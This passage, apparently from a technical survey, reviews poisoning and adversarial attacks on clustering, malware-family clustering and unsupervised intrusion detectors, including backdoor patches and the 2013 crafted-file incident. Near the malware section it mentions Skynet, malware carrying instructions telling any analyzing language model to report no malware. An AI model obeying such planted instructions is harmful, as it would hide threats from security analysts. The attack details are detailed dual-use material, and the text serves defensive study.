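Limits and trimming both target extreme values, so an attacker can try ordinary-looking ones. In *Suspicion-Free Adversarial Attacks on Clustering Algorithms*, Chhabra, Roy and Mohapatra (2020) alter one existing item so that other, unaltered items change cluster. They call these other items spill-over samples.

Suppose two clusters, each with 100 items, are centered at 0 and 10, so the border between them is at 5. The attacker moves an item from 4.9 to 10. This shifts the left center to about −0.05, while the right center stays at 10 because the new item lies on it. The border is now at 4.975, so an untouched item at 4.98 switches to the right cluster. That switch moves the border to about 4.925, so an item at 4.95 would switch too.

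The existence result for k-means generalizes this. Let *x* be the item that the attacker moves onto the other cluster's center **c**₂, and let **c**₁ and *n*₁ be the center and size of the cluster it leaves. An untouched item **y** in that cluster ends up closer to **c**₂ if

$$\|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{c}_2\|^2 - \|\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{c}_1\|^2 \;<\; \|\mathbf{s}\|^2 + 2\,\mathbf{s}\cdot(\mathbf{y}-\mathbf{c}_1), \qquad \mathbf{s} = \frac{\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{c}_1}{n_1-1}$$

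The vector **s** is the distance and direction that the center of the shrunken cluster moves. For the item at 4.98, the left side is 0.40 and the right side is about 0.50. The theorem doesn't guarantee a spill-over, which happens only if some item lies in the thin strip that the border crosses. In a cluster of 10,000 items, the strip is about 100 times thinner but also about 100 times more crowded, so moving one item should shift roughly the same number of others, which is a much smaller share of the data.

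A second theorem covers an attacker who knows the program's distance measure only approximately. Its proof shows that spill-over can still happen under the true measure, but not that it must happen.

The attacker needs the data and the clustering program's output, but doesn't need to know which algorithm the program uses. The attack picks the item in one cluster that is closest to the other cluster's center, then searches for the change to that item that most alters the clustering, measured by the same distance between clusterings as in the bridge attacks. Chhabra and colleagues limit how much each feature can change so that the altered item looks less unusual than the most unusual tenth of the data.

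Chhabra and colleagues tested six pairs of clusters, with 61 to 224 items per cluster. With k-means, the attack moved two wheat kernels in one test and five hand postures in another to the wrong cluster, including the altered item each time. The largest effects came with Ward's method, a form of hierarchical clustering that always merges the two clusters whose union increases the total squared distance least. With this method, altering one image of a handwritten digit put 24 images in the wrong cluster. The researchers have no theorem for Ward's method.

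### Poisoning a program that the attacker can only query

An attacker who may alter more than one item can do more damage. In *A black-box adversarial attack for poisoning clustering*, the attacker sees the data and can submit altered versions of it to the clustering program, but knows nothing about how the program works. The aim is to find the changes ε to the data *X* that minimize

$$\text{AMI}\big(\mathcal{C}(X),\, \mathcal{C}(X+\epsilon)\big) + \lambda\, \|\epsilon\|_0 \, \|\epsilon\|_\infty$$

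𝒞 is the clustering program. AMI, the adjusted mutual information, is 1 if two clusterings are identical and about 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. The other term multiplies the number of altered values by the largest alteration, which favors small changes to few values. Cinà and colleagues search for ε with a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by recombining and randomly varying earlier ones:

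1. Start with one random set of changes.
2. Pick an earlier set, favoring those that scored well, and mix it with the latest one.
3. Alter about 5 percent of the values at random and reset a few to zero.
4. Submit the altered data, score the result, keep the new set and return to step 2.

The attack stops after 110 queries and uses the best set it has found. It keeps the search this short by considering only changes that push items toward the center of a chosen target cluster. Cinà and colleagues prove that the search almost surely reaches the best solution eventually, but they don't bound the number of queries this takes, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the result after 110 is the best one.

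One test used 800 photographs of ankle boots and 800 of shirts. The attacker altered between 1 and 60 percent of the boots, or at most 30 percent of all the data. Other tests shifted images of airplanes and frogs toward images of automobiles, and newsgroup posts about baseball toward posts about gun politics. Clustering quality fell as the changes grew for every algorithm tested, including k-means run 20 times with the best result kept. It also fell when the attacker designed the changes using one sample of boots and shirts and the algorithm clustered another, although both samples came from the same source.

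Cinà and colleagues also limited their attack to one altered item, to compare it with the spill-over attack. Both attacks had the same limit on how much each feature could change. The table gives the number of misclustered items and, after the slash, the number of features altered.

| Data | Algorithm | Features per item | Spill-over attack | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits 3 and 2 | Ward | 784 | 2 / 413 | 12 / 30 |
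| MNIST digits 4 and 1 | Ward | 784 | 11 / 152 | 12 / 75 |
| Smaller digit images, 9 and 8 | Ward | 64 | 21 / 54 | 21 / 7 |
| Smaller digit images, 4 and 1 | Ward | 64 | 24 / 14 | 24 / 7 |
| Wheat kernels | k-means | 7 | 2 / 7 | 2 / 3 |
| Hand postures | k-means | 9 | 5 / 9 | 5 / 1 |

The genetic attack mostly matches the spill-over attack's damage while altering far fewer features. The spill-over attack produced pixels brighter than an image allows. Capping them at the maximum valid brightness reduced the number of misclustered digits from 24 to 21 in one case and from 11 to 9 in another, so limits on feature values barely weaken this kind of attack.

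### Chains through dense regions

Density-based clustering doesn't use centers, so an attacker can't capture one. In DBSCAN, the best-known algorithm of this type, a core point is a point with at least MinPts points, itself included, within distance ε. DBSCAN puts core points within ε of one another in the same cluster, adds the other points within ε of them, and labels everything else noise. In the numerical example, it labels the injected 1000 as noise. But with ε = 2 and MinPts = 3, injected points at 4 and 6 are core points and link the two groups, as they do under single linkage.

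Crussell and Kegelmeyer (2015), in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, used such chains against AnDarwin, a tool that finds plagiarized Android apps. AnDarwin represents each app as a set of features taken from its code and clusters apps whose sets are similar enough, measured as the number of shared features divided by the number found in either app. A cluster with apps by several authors suggests that one of them copied. The attacker publishes fake apps that merge unrelated clusters, so that the analyst loses confidence in the tool or wastes time on false accusations. Crussell and Kegelmeyer call the fake apps data mines and this type of availability attack a confidence attack.

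Suppose two apps of equal size have no features in common, and each mine swaps a share *x* of one app's features for the other's. Neighboring mines then have a similarity of (1 − *x*)/(1 + *x*). Setting this equal to the threshold *T* gives the number of mines needed:

$$\frac{1+T}{1-T} - 1$$

At a threshold of 0.8, each step can swap one-ninth of the features, so eight mines bridge the gap regardless of cluster size. Raising MinPts forces the attacker to pack the mines more tightly so each has enough neighbors. The formula in the supplementary material to *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit* gives about 17 mines for MinPts = 5, plus at most 10 more to ensure that both ends of the chain are core points. Connecting apps of very different sizes also takes extra mines.

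Crussell and Kegelmeyer tested the attack on 273 clusters containing 1,394 apps and found that a few merges greatly reduced the accuracy of plagiarism detection. They warn that an analyst who raises the threshold or MinPts to make the attack harder will also miss real copies.

Crussell and Kegelmeyer's own defense trains a classifier on measures of how much of an outlier each app is, then removes the apps that look injected. Training it on only five simulated merges gave near-perfect recovery, and the defense worked as long as the defender assumed less tampering than had happened. Recovery was less stable after many merges when the attacker started with the clusters that had the most original apps. The classifier was also trained and tested on the same merging strategy, which Crussell and Kegelmeyer admit is unrealistic.

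A query attack on density-based clustering is slow because every query clusters the whole data set again. *Sonic* (Villani, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with an approximate algorithm that updates an existing clustering when a few items change. It assumes an attacker who knows the target algorithm, unlike one who can only query it. Against HDBSCAN\*, a successor to DBSCAN that adapts to clusters of different densities, the attack did about as much damage as one that reclustered everything each time. With 1 percent of the items altered, it was 27 times faster on 4,000 handwritten digits and 84 times faster on a larger set of color photographs. In the 2024 preprint, the altered data also harmed other algorithms, but Ward's method and average and complete linkage resisted better than single linkage.

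### Deep clustering

Deep clustering trains a neural network to turn each item, usually an image, into numbers that are easy to group. After training, the network stays fixed and sorts new images into clusters. In *On the Robustness of Deep Clustering Models*, Chhabra, Sekhari and Mohapatra (2022) trained a second network to add faint noise to these new images so as to change their cluster probabilities as much as possible. This is not poisoning, because the clustering model never learns from the altered images.

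Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures agreement between the clusters and the true classes. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, the noise reduced the NMI of SPICE, a leading model, by 83.9 percent and that of RUC, a model designed to resist such noise, by 67.9 percent. Noise designed against the researchers' own model also significantly degraded Face++, a commercial service that groups photographs of faces.

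Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering*, poisoned the training data instead. Contrastive clustering makes two randomly cropped and recolored copies of each training image and trains the network to give both copies similar feature vectors and the same cluster. A small colored patch that remains in both copies is easy to match, so the network learns to group images by it. In the tests, each class had its own patch, and after training, Zhou and colleagues put a different class's patch on each test image. The table gives the percentage of images in the right cluster, without and with the patch.

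| Share of training images poisoned | ImageNet-10 | ImageNet-Dogs | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.5 / 89.0 | 36.6 / 36.5 | 74.8 / 74.5 |
| 5% | 88.9 / 86.8 | 40.5 / 16.7 | 78.7 / 9.3 |
| 10% | 88.4 / 73.3 | 25.1 / 10.1 | 76.5 / 10.4 |
| 15% | 88.8 / 61.8 | 37.2 / 9.6 | 75.1 / 9.6 |
| 20% | 90.2 / 58.4 | 35.1 / 7.2 | 74.5 / 8.4 |

This is an integrity attack, since the model groups images without a patch about as well as before. The one clear exception is ImageNet-Dogs at 10 percent, where clean accuracy also fell.

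The STL-10 figures look worse than random sorting. With ten equally large classes, the best matching of clusters to classes always gives at least 10 percent accuracy, so Zhou and colleagues probably kept the matching from the clean images. Images of one class could then stay together and still count as wrong because they had moved to another class's cluster. The NMI of 43.6 out of 100 on patched images at 10 percent poisoning fits that explanation.

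Zhou and colleagues assume in their threat model that the attacker has no class labels, but in these tests they used the labels to give each class its own patch. Accuracy on patched images was 80.5 percent when they poisoned only one class of ImageNet-10 and 73.3 percent when they poisoned every class at the same 10 percent rate.

The attack lowered the accuracy of three other contrastive models on ImageNet-10 from about 90 percent to between 28.8 and 70.9 percent. As a defense, Zhou and colleagues retrained the poisoned model to imitate a clean one, using a hand-checked tenth of the data. Accuracy on patched images rose from 73.3 to 85.8 percent. But this defense requires a clean model, which the defender could simply use instead if it is good enough.

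## Attacks on the clustering of malware into families

Antivirus companies receive far more suspicious files than people can examine. Sunbelt Software, for example, gathered between 3,760 and 6,746 samples a day in the first week of August 2009. Many samples are variants of known programs, so companies sort them into families. Analysts can then study a few members of each family, write one signature for all of them, and notice when a new family appears. Because a new family has no label yet, companies cluster the samples instead of training a classifier on known families alone.

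### Grouping programs by what they do

Much malware is polymorphic, but its copies still behave similarly when run, such as by changing the same settings or system files. Rieck, Trinius and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Analysis of Malware Behavior using Machine Learning*, therefore ran each sample and clustered the samples by behavior. Their method is the basis of the open-source tool Malheur.

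Companies collect samples from honeypots, spam traps (mailboxes that exist only to attract junk mail), antivirus programs on customers' computers, and one another. They can also get them from VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with many antivirus programs. Anyone, including malware authors, can upload files there.

Malheur processes a sample in four steps:

1. A sandbox, an isolated test system, runs the sample and logs its system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system.
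2. Malheur works with a numeric code for each call. For example, 03 05 stands for moving a file. Details such as file names follow the code, and the analyst decides how many of them to compare. At level 1, only the type of call counts.
3. Malheur notes which sequences of *q* consecutive calls occur in the log. Each possible sequence is a feature, with the value 1 if it occurs and 0 if it does not. Malheur then scales the values so that every sample's vector has length 1, which makes long and short logs comparable.
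4. Malheur clusters the vectors.

With *q* = 1 at level 1, a program is simply the set of call types it uses. If two programs use *a* and *b* types and have *c* in common, the distance between them is

$$d = \sqrt{2 - \frac{2c}{\sqrt{ab}}}$$

Two programs that use the same types are at distance 0, and two that share none are at distance √2, or about 1.41. Two programs that use four types each and share two are at distance 1.

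To save time, Malheur normally uses complete linkage to cluster only a small set of typical samples, called prototypes, and assigns every other sample to the cluster of its nearest prototype. Rieck and colleagues tested this on 3,133 samples from 24 known families and got an F-measure of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect result. The F-measure combines precision, the share of samples that belong to the largest family in their cluster, and recall, the share that are in the main cluster of their family.

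### Building a bridge from a working program

Konrad Rieck later helped to attack Malheur, his own tool. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering*, first presented at a workshop in 2014, he, Battista Biggio and five other researchers tried to change the clustering of other people's samples as much as possible. They assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the samples, the features, the algorithm and the cutoff distance. Knowing the features is realistic, since Malheur's code is public.

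The attacker uses the bridge heuristics described earlier to target the midpoint between two neighboring clusters. With ordinary numeric features, the midpoint is the average of the two samples on either side. But Malheur's features record only whether a call occurs, so the average usually does not correspond to any possible program.

Malheur computes the vector from what a program does in the sandbox, so besides finding a valid vector, the attacker has to supply a working program that produces it. The program should also still be malware, because a company might otherwise discard it in a preliminary antivirus check before clustering.

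The researchers therefore start from a real malware sample and only add behavior, because removing a system call could break the code that depends on it, while extra calls leave the original code intact. If the attacker needs the feature "moves a file" at level 1, the program can create a useless file and move it. Longer sequences take a little more care, but appending the new calls after the original ones preserves the existing sequences.

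For each gap, the attacker copies the neighbor that uses fewer types of call, then adds types that only the other neighbor uses, until the copy is about equally far from both. If the data already contain a sample with the same vector, the attacker discards the copy and tries the next best gap.

In the example of two programs that each use four types of call and share two, the attacker can copy the first program and add the two types that only the second uses. The copy has six types and is 0.61 away from each original. At a cutoff of 0.63, single linkage puts all three programs in one cluster. At a cutoff of 0.49, the attacker needs two more programs, each a copy of one original with one type added that only the other original uses. No step in the chain is then longer than 0.46.

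### Forty clusters become one

The researchers ran Malheur in a simplified setup, with *q* = 1, level 1, single linkage and no prototypes. They randomly split each of two collections in half, used one half to find the cutoff with the best F-measure, and attacked the clustering of the other half. They averaged the results over five splits.

| | Malheur data | Malware from 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 3,131 | 657 |
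| Types of call | 85 | 78 |
| Average cutoff | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Effect of the strongest attack | 40 clusters fell to 5 with 2% injected samples and to 1 with 5% | Some clusters merged, then further samples did no more damage |

Half of the Malheur data is about 1,565 samples, so 2 percent is about 31 programs. Adding these programs eliminated 35 clusters, so some programs joined more than two clusters at once. The versions of the attack that don't rerun the clustering need less computation, but they needed slightly more samples for similar damage.

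The Malheur data appear to be the 24-family collection that Rieck and colleagues used. If all the families end up in one cluster, recall is perfect, but precision falls to the largest family's share of the samples, about 10 percent. The F-measure is then about 0.17.

In the earlier experiments on hierarchical clustering, bridges mostly split clusters because the algorithm could choose a new cutoff after every injected item. Here the cutoff came from the other half of the data, and the bridges merged clusters instead.

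Copying random samples and adding random calls had no effect, as in the earlier malware experiment. An attacker who knew the true families and chose the programs that lowered the F-measure most did no better than one who only measured how much the clustering changed, so an attacker doesn't need to know the families.

The attack on the 2013 malware was weaker but still did serious damage. The distance between the clean and poisoned clusterings reached 250. This distance is the square root of twice the number of pairs of samples whose grouping changed, so the attack changed 31,250 of the 53,956 pairs among the 329 samples, or 58 percent. The researchers misinterpret the distance as 250 changed pairs.

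They suspect that the smaller number of features limited the attack on this collection, but 78 is not much less than 85. Another possible reason is that the collection's clusters have less behavior in common. At a cutoff of 0.63, a single copy can join two programs of equal size only if they share at least 44 percent of their types. A chain of several copies could join programs that share less, but, as before, the attack that reruns the clustering tends not to start such a chain.

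### What an attacker with less knowledge could do

The researchers left tests of an attacker with limited knowledge to future work, so the 2 percent figure describes the worst case. They expect that an attacker who doesn't know the cutoff could assume a low one and send more samples. In the example above, an attacker who assumed 0.49 when the true cutoff was 0.63 would send three programs instead of one.

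Not knowing the data is harder for an attacker to make up for. A substitute set from public services would lack the samples that companies get from their own customers, and nobody measured how much damage an attack based on such a set would still do.

The setup also differs from the one Rieck and colleagues designed. Attacking Malheur would require a substantially different method because it uses prototypes and complete linkage, and the researchers again left this for later. Biggio and others reported a successful attack on complete linkage with malware data the same year, but not on Malheur. The paper also describes changes to feature vectors, not modified programs run in a sandbox. This is probably the smallest gap between the experiment and a real attack, since adding harmless calls to one's own program should be easy.

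### Consequences for the analyst

An analyst who trusts a merged cluster may write a signature from samples of several families. That signature is likely to be so general that it matches harmless programs or so narrow that it misses some of the malware. The researchers also point out that the analyst would have more trouble choosing the right removal tool for an infected computer.

The error could persist in daily use because Malheur keeps the prototypes of the clusters it finds, compares each new batch with them, and clusters only the samples that match none. If a poisoned batch merged ten families, the next day's samples from all ten could match the merged cluster's prototypes and so not be clustered. An analyst should investigate a sudden drop in the number of clusters before storing the result. Repeating the clustering without samples from public upload sites would be a useful check,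 since it would remove any bridge built from uploads.

The researchers only sketch countermeasures. They suggest studying whether fewer features, and tighter limits on how an attacker can change them, would make clustering more robust. They also argue that changing the features can hardly fix the problem, because the weakness is in the clustering algorithm, and call for new algorithms that tolerate malicious data. The two positions are compatible if using fewer features makes the attack harder without preventing it, as the 2013 collection perhaps suggests. Guralnik and colleagues later attempted such a defense with an entropy check that rejects a sample if it suddenly simplifies the cluster tree.

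### Crafted files in Microsoft's antivirus system

The clearest case of poisoned malware data outside the laboratory affected a program that generated signatures. In March 2013, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a file utility as malware. Jia and Batchelder (2013), who both worked at Microsoft, report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

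They traced the errors to hundreds of files that had arrived the day before. Someone had added fragments of the patterns that Microsoft and other companies used to recognize malware to clean files. Batchelder and Jia (2013) put the number at about 300 in their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, and describe how the files spread. The attacker uploaded them to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Many companies flagged the files and passed them on. Microsoft's system misclassified them as disguised malware and generated a signature from code that also occurred in the clean originals.

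About 2,000 more crafted files followed from late April 2013, this time apparently to find weaknesses in the signatures themselves. They nearly caused another false alarm. Two crafted files ended up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that rates antivirus products.

This was an availability attack that harmed a working system by causing false alarms. But the system combined automatic classification with signature generation, and Batchelder and Jia do not mention clustering. The case is good evidence that attackers can get crafted files into a company's data through public uploads, which Biggio, Rieck and their co-authors had only assumed. It provides little evidence about whether bridges between clusters would work in practice.

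Microsoft asked partners to attest to the source of the samples they shared, and its automated rules stopped giving credit for other companies' detections. It also began to look for crafted clean files and used a stricter type of signature on them. Attesting to sources could also help against bridge attacks by making it harder for anonymous uploads to pass for malware found on customers' computers.

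Antivirus companies may also have poisoned one another's data. In 2015 Reuters, citing anonymous former employees, reported that Kaspersky had tricked competitors' products into flagging good files as malicious. According to Krebs on Security (2015), Kaspersky's head called the story "complete BS" and said his firm had been a victim too. But the chief executive of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, said both Dr.Web and Kaspersky had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted shared samples.

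### The ransomware mutants on VirusTotal

The case "VirusTotal Poisoning" is more closely related to malware families. It appears in *ATLAS* (2020), a catalog of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American nonprofit research organization MITRE. The threat research team of the antivirus company McAfee reported the case, and the attacker is unknown.

The team noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks files and demands payment. Someone had uploaded many samples to VirusTotal within a short time. The samples had equivalent text strings, the same compile time, and code that was between 74 and 98 percent similar. The team concluded that someone had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one original into many mutants. Most of the mutants would not run, but several antivirus companies still assigned them to the ransomware family.

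The entry also claims that the mutants poisoned the data that machine learning models use to recognize the family. It does not name a model, measure any error or cite a published report. The first version, in MITRE's *added VirusTotal case-study*, listed the poisoning of the models as a step in the attack and named Christiaan Beek of McAfee as the reporter. A later edit, *updated case study mapping and source*, said instead that the files "could" poison the models. The present entry again states the poisoning as fact, but applies it to the data set. The entry in AVID (2023), another public database, repeats the description and credits McAfee, so it is not independent confirmation.

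The case therefore documents poisoned data and mistaken labels, but no damage to a learner. The mutants would probably have had little effect on Malheur, because a file that does not run produces no behavior to cluster, and a mutant that does run should behave like the original and join its cluster. The mutants could do more harm to a program that learns from code, or to anyone who counts samples to judge how common a family is.

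### Family labels and more recent work

Mistaken labels could still affect clustering indirectly, because researchers use antivirus labels to set the cutoff. Rieck and colleagues accepted a family label only if a majority of six antivirus products agreed on it, because individual products are inconsistent. For the 2013 malware, Biggio, Rieck and their co-authors used only the labels from Kaspersky's scanner. A majority vote protects against independent mistakes, but companies can flag the same crafted file after receiving it from one another, as happened in the 2013 case. If all six products copied a label this way, their agreement would be little more evidence than a single product's label.

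Recent work on malware data mostly concerns other kinds of learners. The 2026 attacks on drift detectors, described with the centroid detector, poisoned a neural network that learns from labeled files. A 2025 ATLAS entry describes Skynet, an unfinished malware program that someone uploaded to VirusTotal. The program contained instructions for any language model analyzing it to report no malware. Check Point Research, which discovered the program, found that the instructions did not work on the models it tested. The instructions were meant to change a model's output when it examined the file, and did not involve the model's training data.

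## Autoencoders and one-class detectors trained on contaminated data

Many newer intrusion detectors use neural networks because these networks can model normal behavior that does not fit a sphere or a few straight directions. Most of these detectors are designed to train on clean data, and several research groups have measured the effect of attacks in the training data.

### Compressing and rebuilding

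An autoencoder is a neural network with a narrow middle. Its first half compresses each item into a few numbers, called the code, and its second half rebuilds the item from them. Training adjusts both halves to minimize the total reconstruction error, where an item's error is the squared difference between it and its rebuilt version. The code is too small to store everything, so the network has to rely on regularities that most of the training data share. It does a poor job of rebuilding items that lack these regularities, and the detector raises an alarm if an item's error exceeds a threshold.

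Suppose an autoencoder takes in the number of requests a device sends and the number of replies it receives, which are equal in normal traffic. It can encode both counts as a single number, their average, and reconstruct them from it. It reconstructs 3 requests and 3 replies exactly, but it reconstructs a flood of 10 requests with no replies as 5 and 5, a Euclidean distance of about 7.1 from the input.

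If the training data contain floods, the network can learn to reconstruct them too. It could use a different code, twice the replies minus the requests, which is 3 for the normal item and −10 for the flood. The second half of the network could then turn a positive code into equal numbers of requests and replies, and a negative code into requests without replies, reconstructing both items exactly. PCA with one component could not do this because it can fit only one straight line. A few floods can be enough to change the network because training minimizes squared errors. Ten floods with a squared error of 50 each add as much to the total error as 500 normal items with a squared error of 1 each.

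Contamination can also raise the detection threshold, even if the network never learns to reconstruct the attack. Suppose the operator sets the threshold so that 1 percent of the training pool exceeds it, which gives a threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 clean items. If the pool also contains 20 floods with errors between 6 and 8, the ten or so items above the threshold are all floods, and the threshold rises to about 7. Every attack with a smaller error then goes undetected, and the false alarms disappear, which the operator may see as an improvement. In general, the attacker controls the threshold once attacks make up a larger share of the pool than the operator allows above it.

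### A boundary around normal data

One-class detectors learn a boundary that encloses most of the training data. The one-class support vector machine (SVM), from 1999, maps the training items into a higher-dimensional space and finds the flat surface that best separates them from the origin. The operator chooses a number ν, and at most a fraction ν of the training items can fall on the origin's side of the surface, where they are rejected. Suppose ν is 5 percent and 6 percent of the training items are identical copies of one attack. The copies all fall on the same side, and there are too many of them to reject, so the detector accepts them all.

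Deep SVDD (deep support vector data description), published in 2018, replaces the fixed mapping with a neural network φ and chooses the network's weights *W* to minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\|\varphi(\mathbf{x}_i;W)-\mathbf{c}\right\|^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$$

The first term pulls all *n* training items toward a center **c**, and the second keeps the weights small. An item's anomaly score is its distance from **c**. The center stays fixed during training, so an attacker cannot drag it toward a target as they can with the centroid detector. But training also pulls the attacks in the pool toward the center, and later attacks that resemble them also end up near it.

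### A detector that trains on its own verdicts

*Robustness of Deep Autoencoders in Intrusion Detection under Adversarial Contamination* (Madani and Vlajic, 2018) is an early test of a contaminated autoencoder. It compares the autoencoder with a detector based on principal components when both retrain without supervision. Like the backbone detector retrained weekly, each one classified new records, added those it classified as normal with high confidence to its training data, and retrained. The autoencoder had layers of 50, 10 and 50 neurons and trained on 812,814 normal records from an old benchmark of simulated military traffic.

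The autoencoder's detection rate stayed more stable than the other detector's. The test is weak evidence about deliberate poisoning, though, because the contamination consisted of recorded attacks that the autoencoder had missed. Such attacks probably already have small reconstruction errors, so training on them changes the network less than training on inputs it reconstructs badly.

Research on industrial plants has also focused on detectors that keep retraining. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* notes that contamination of the initial training data has been studied much less.

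### Six deep detectors on dirty network data

In *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022) trained six deep detectors for computer networks on normal records mixed with 0, 5, 8 or 12 percent attack records, 20 times for each setting. They measured the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are real attacks) with the detection rate and is 100 for a perfect detector.

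The table gives the average F1 scores. KDDCUP and NSL-KDD are versions of the old military benchmark, and IDS2018 contains simulated traffic from a larger and more modern network.

| Detector | What marks an anomaly | KDDCUP at 0 / 12% | NSL-KDD at 0 / 12% | IDS2018 at 0 / 5 / 8 / 12% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | Large reconstruction error | 93.8 / 69.9 | 94.1 / 81.1 | 63.0 / 53.1 / 45.3 / 42.0 |
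| DUAD | The same, after repeatedly filtering its training data | 96.6 / 88.0 | 91.7 / 91.5 | 67.5 / 56.5 / 51.3 / 43.7 |
| DAGMM | Low density under a mixture of bell curves | 93.8 / 40.7 | 86.0 / 77.7 | 41.7 / 30.4 / 25.7 / 15.9 |
| DSEBM | High value of a learned energy function | 96.7 / 92.5 | 93.4 / 78.5 | 32.9 / 32.5 / 32.3 / 31.8 |
| ALAD | Large reconstruction error inside a second network | 94.7 / 82.6 | 89.4 / 83.7 | 49.5 / 39.8 / 35.7 / 35.0 |
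| NeuTraLAD | Poor match between an item and its learned variations | 93.7 / 81.7 | 94.4 / 82.1 | 61.7 / 49.1 / 30.0 / 24.8 |

DUAD resisted contamination best on NSL-KDD. It periodically clusters its training data and keeps only the clusters with low variance, on the assumption that attacks vary more than normal traffic. On IDS2018, many attacks resemble normal traffic, so this filter could not remove them, and DUAD's score fell by more than a third. DAGMM has no way to handle outliers, so attacks in the training data shift its estimate of where normal traffic is dense.

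DSEBM's steady F1 scores on IDS2018 don't show that it is robust, because it scored only 32.9 even with clean training data. At least 19 percent of the test records are attacks, so a detector that flagged every record would score about 33 or more. Scores below that level in the table suggest that the threshold search, which was meant to maximize F1, did not consider every threshold.

Another reason KDDCUP is weak evidence is that Nkashama and colleagues swapped its labels, because about 80 percent of the extract is attack traffic. The detectors learned attacks as normal, and the contamination was ordinary traffic. Nkashama and colleagues warn that results on the two older data sets could be misleading about real networks.

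They set every threshold using a labeled fifth of the test data, so contamination could not inflate the thresholds, and the losses come from the models alone. An operator who sets the threshold from the contaminated pool could see larger losses.

The most telling experiment contaminated the training data with a single kind of attack, Bot traffic from computers under an intruder's remote control. At 1 percent contamination, the autoencoder no longer detected any Bot attacks, though its overall F1 score fell only from 63 to 53. An intruder who is already active while the operator collects training data can thus stay hidden afterward without designing any poison. When a random mix of attacks made up 5 percent of the data, the damage was less concentrated on one kind of attack. The autoencoder caught more infiltration and SQL injection attacks than before, but it also raised more false alarms.

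Deliberately designed poison may need far less data. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) report backdoors planted with as little as 0.001 percent of the training data, though this result is not specific to unsupervised learning. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025) reviewed the literature in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* and found published poisoning attacks against most unsupervised models.

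### Cleaning in the first ten passes

An operator can respond to contamination by changing the detector or cleaning the data. *Deep Learning for Network Anomaly Detection under Data Contamination* (2024) changes the detector by constraining the autoencoder's latent code during training. Such changes work only for the model they were designed for, and other robust detectors, including DUAD, require the contamination rate, which operators rarely know.

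Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, clean the data before any detector sees them. Nkashama is one of the co-authors. Their method, Bopeto (Lingala for "hygiene"), uses an autoencoder that has barely begun to learn:

1. Train an autoencoder on the contaminated data for ten passes.
2. After each pass *t*, measure the cosine similarity *s*⁽ᵗ⁾ between each item and its rebuilt version. It is 1 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, whatever their size.
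3. Compute the changes from one pass to the next, δ⁽ᵗ⁾ = *s*⁽ᵗ⁾ − *s*⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾, and their standard deviation

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\delta^{(t)}-\bar{\delta}\right)^2}$$

4. Run an isolation forest, which flags values that a few random cuts can separate from the rest, on the σ values of all items.
5. Remove the flagged items and train any detector on the remainder.

The idea is that the network soon settles on a way to rebuild normal items but keeps changing how it rebuilds anomalies. If the similarity for a normal item goes 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.87, the changes between successive values have a standard deviation of 0.07. If the similarity for an attack goes 0.5, 0.2, 0.6, 0.3, 0.7, the standard deviation is 0.35. After long training both might be rebuilt equally well, so a single error measurement would not separate them.

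Masakuna and colleagues tested the method on ten data sets, including network traffic, card payments, heart recordings and images. They report that F1 score improved by an average of 11.2 percent and accuracy by 7.3 percent. Cleaning removed up to 100 percent of the contamination and kept at least 90 percent of the normal items. Cleaning took about 10 minutes per data set, compared with about 40 minutes for training the detectors.

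Autoencoders and one-class detectors gained less than that. Averaged over the ten data sets in the paper's main comparison, the F1 score rose from 0.72 to 0.74 for an autoencoder and from 0.65 to 0.70 for Deep SVDD. The autoencoder's score did not improve on five of the ten, but it rose from 0.60 to 0.70 on one set of intrusion data. Much of the average gain across detectors came from simpler ones that had started with very low scores. The local outlier factor, which compares an item's surroundings with those of its neighbors, went from 0.23 to 0.50. The paper's two comparisons also differ on some individual gains. For the autoencoder on the same set of photographs, one found a gain of 0.05 and the other 0.10.

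Bopeto needs no contamination rate from the operator because its isolation forest estimates how many items to flag. As a result, it discards some items even from clean data, and these could include rare but legitimate events such as a yearly backup. The method works poorly when contamination exceeds about 23 percent, because anomalies are then no longer rare among the σ values.

Masakuna and colleagues did not test the method against an attacker who knows it. They used the data sets' own anomalies as contamination, added in nine increasing amounts. An attacker who knew the method might choose items that the network, early in training, learns to rebuild as smoothly as normal ones, or send so many similar items that their σ values look common. Neither attack should be hard to try, because the code is public.

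### Many homes, one shared model

Household devices such as cameras and smart plugs produce too little traffic to train a detector quickly in one home. Pooling the traffic of many homes would help, but it would expose people's habits. In federated learning, each site trains the model on its own data and sends only the trained model to a central server, the aggregator. The aggregator averages the models and sends the result back for another round. If site *i* has *nᵢ* of the *n* data points and a local model *Wᵢ*, the global model is

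$$G = \sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, W_i$$

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning-based IoT Intrusion Detection System*, attacked DÏoT, an anomaly detector for home IoT devices. A security gateway in each home monitors every device's packets and trains one model per device type. The models are neural networks, though not autoencoders, and learn the usual sequences of packets from unlabeled traffic.

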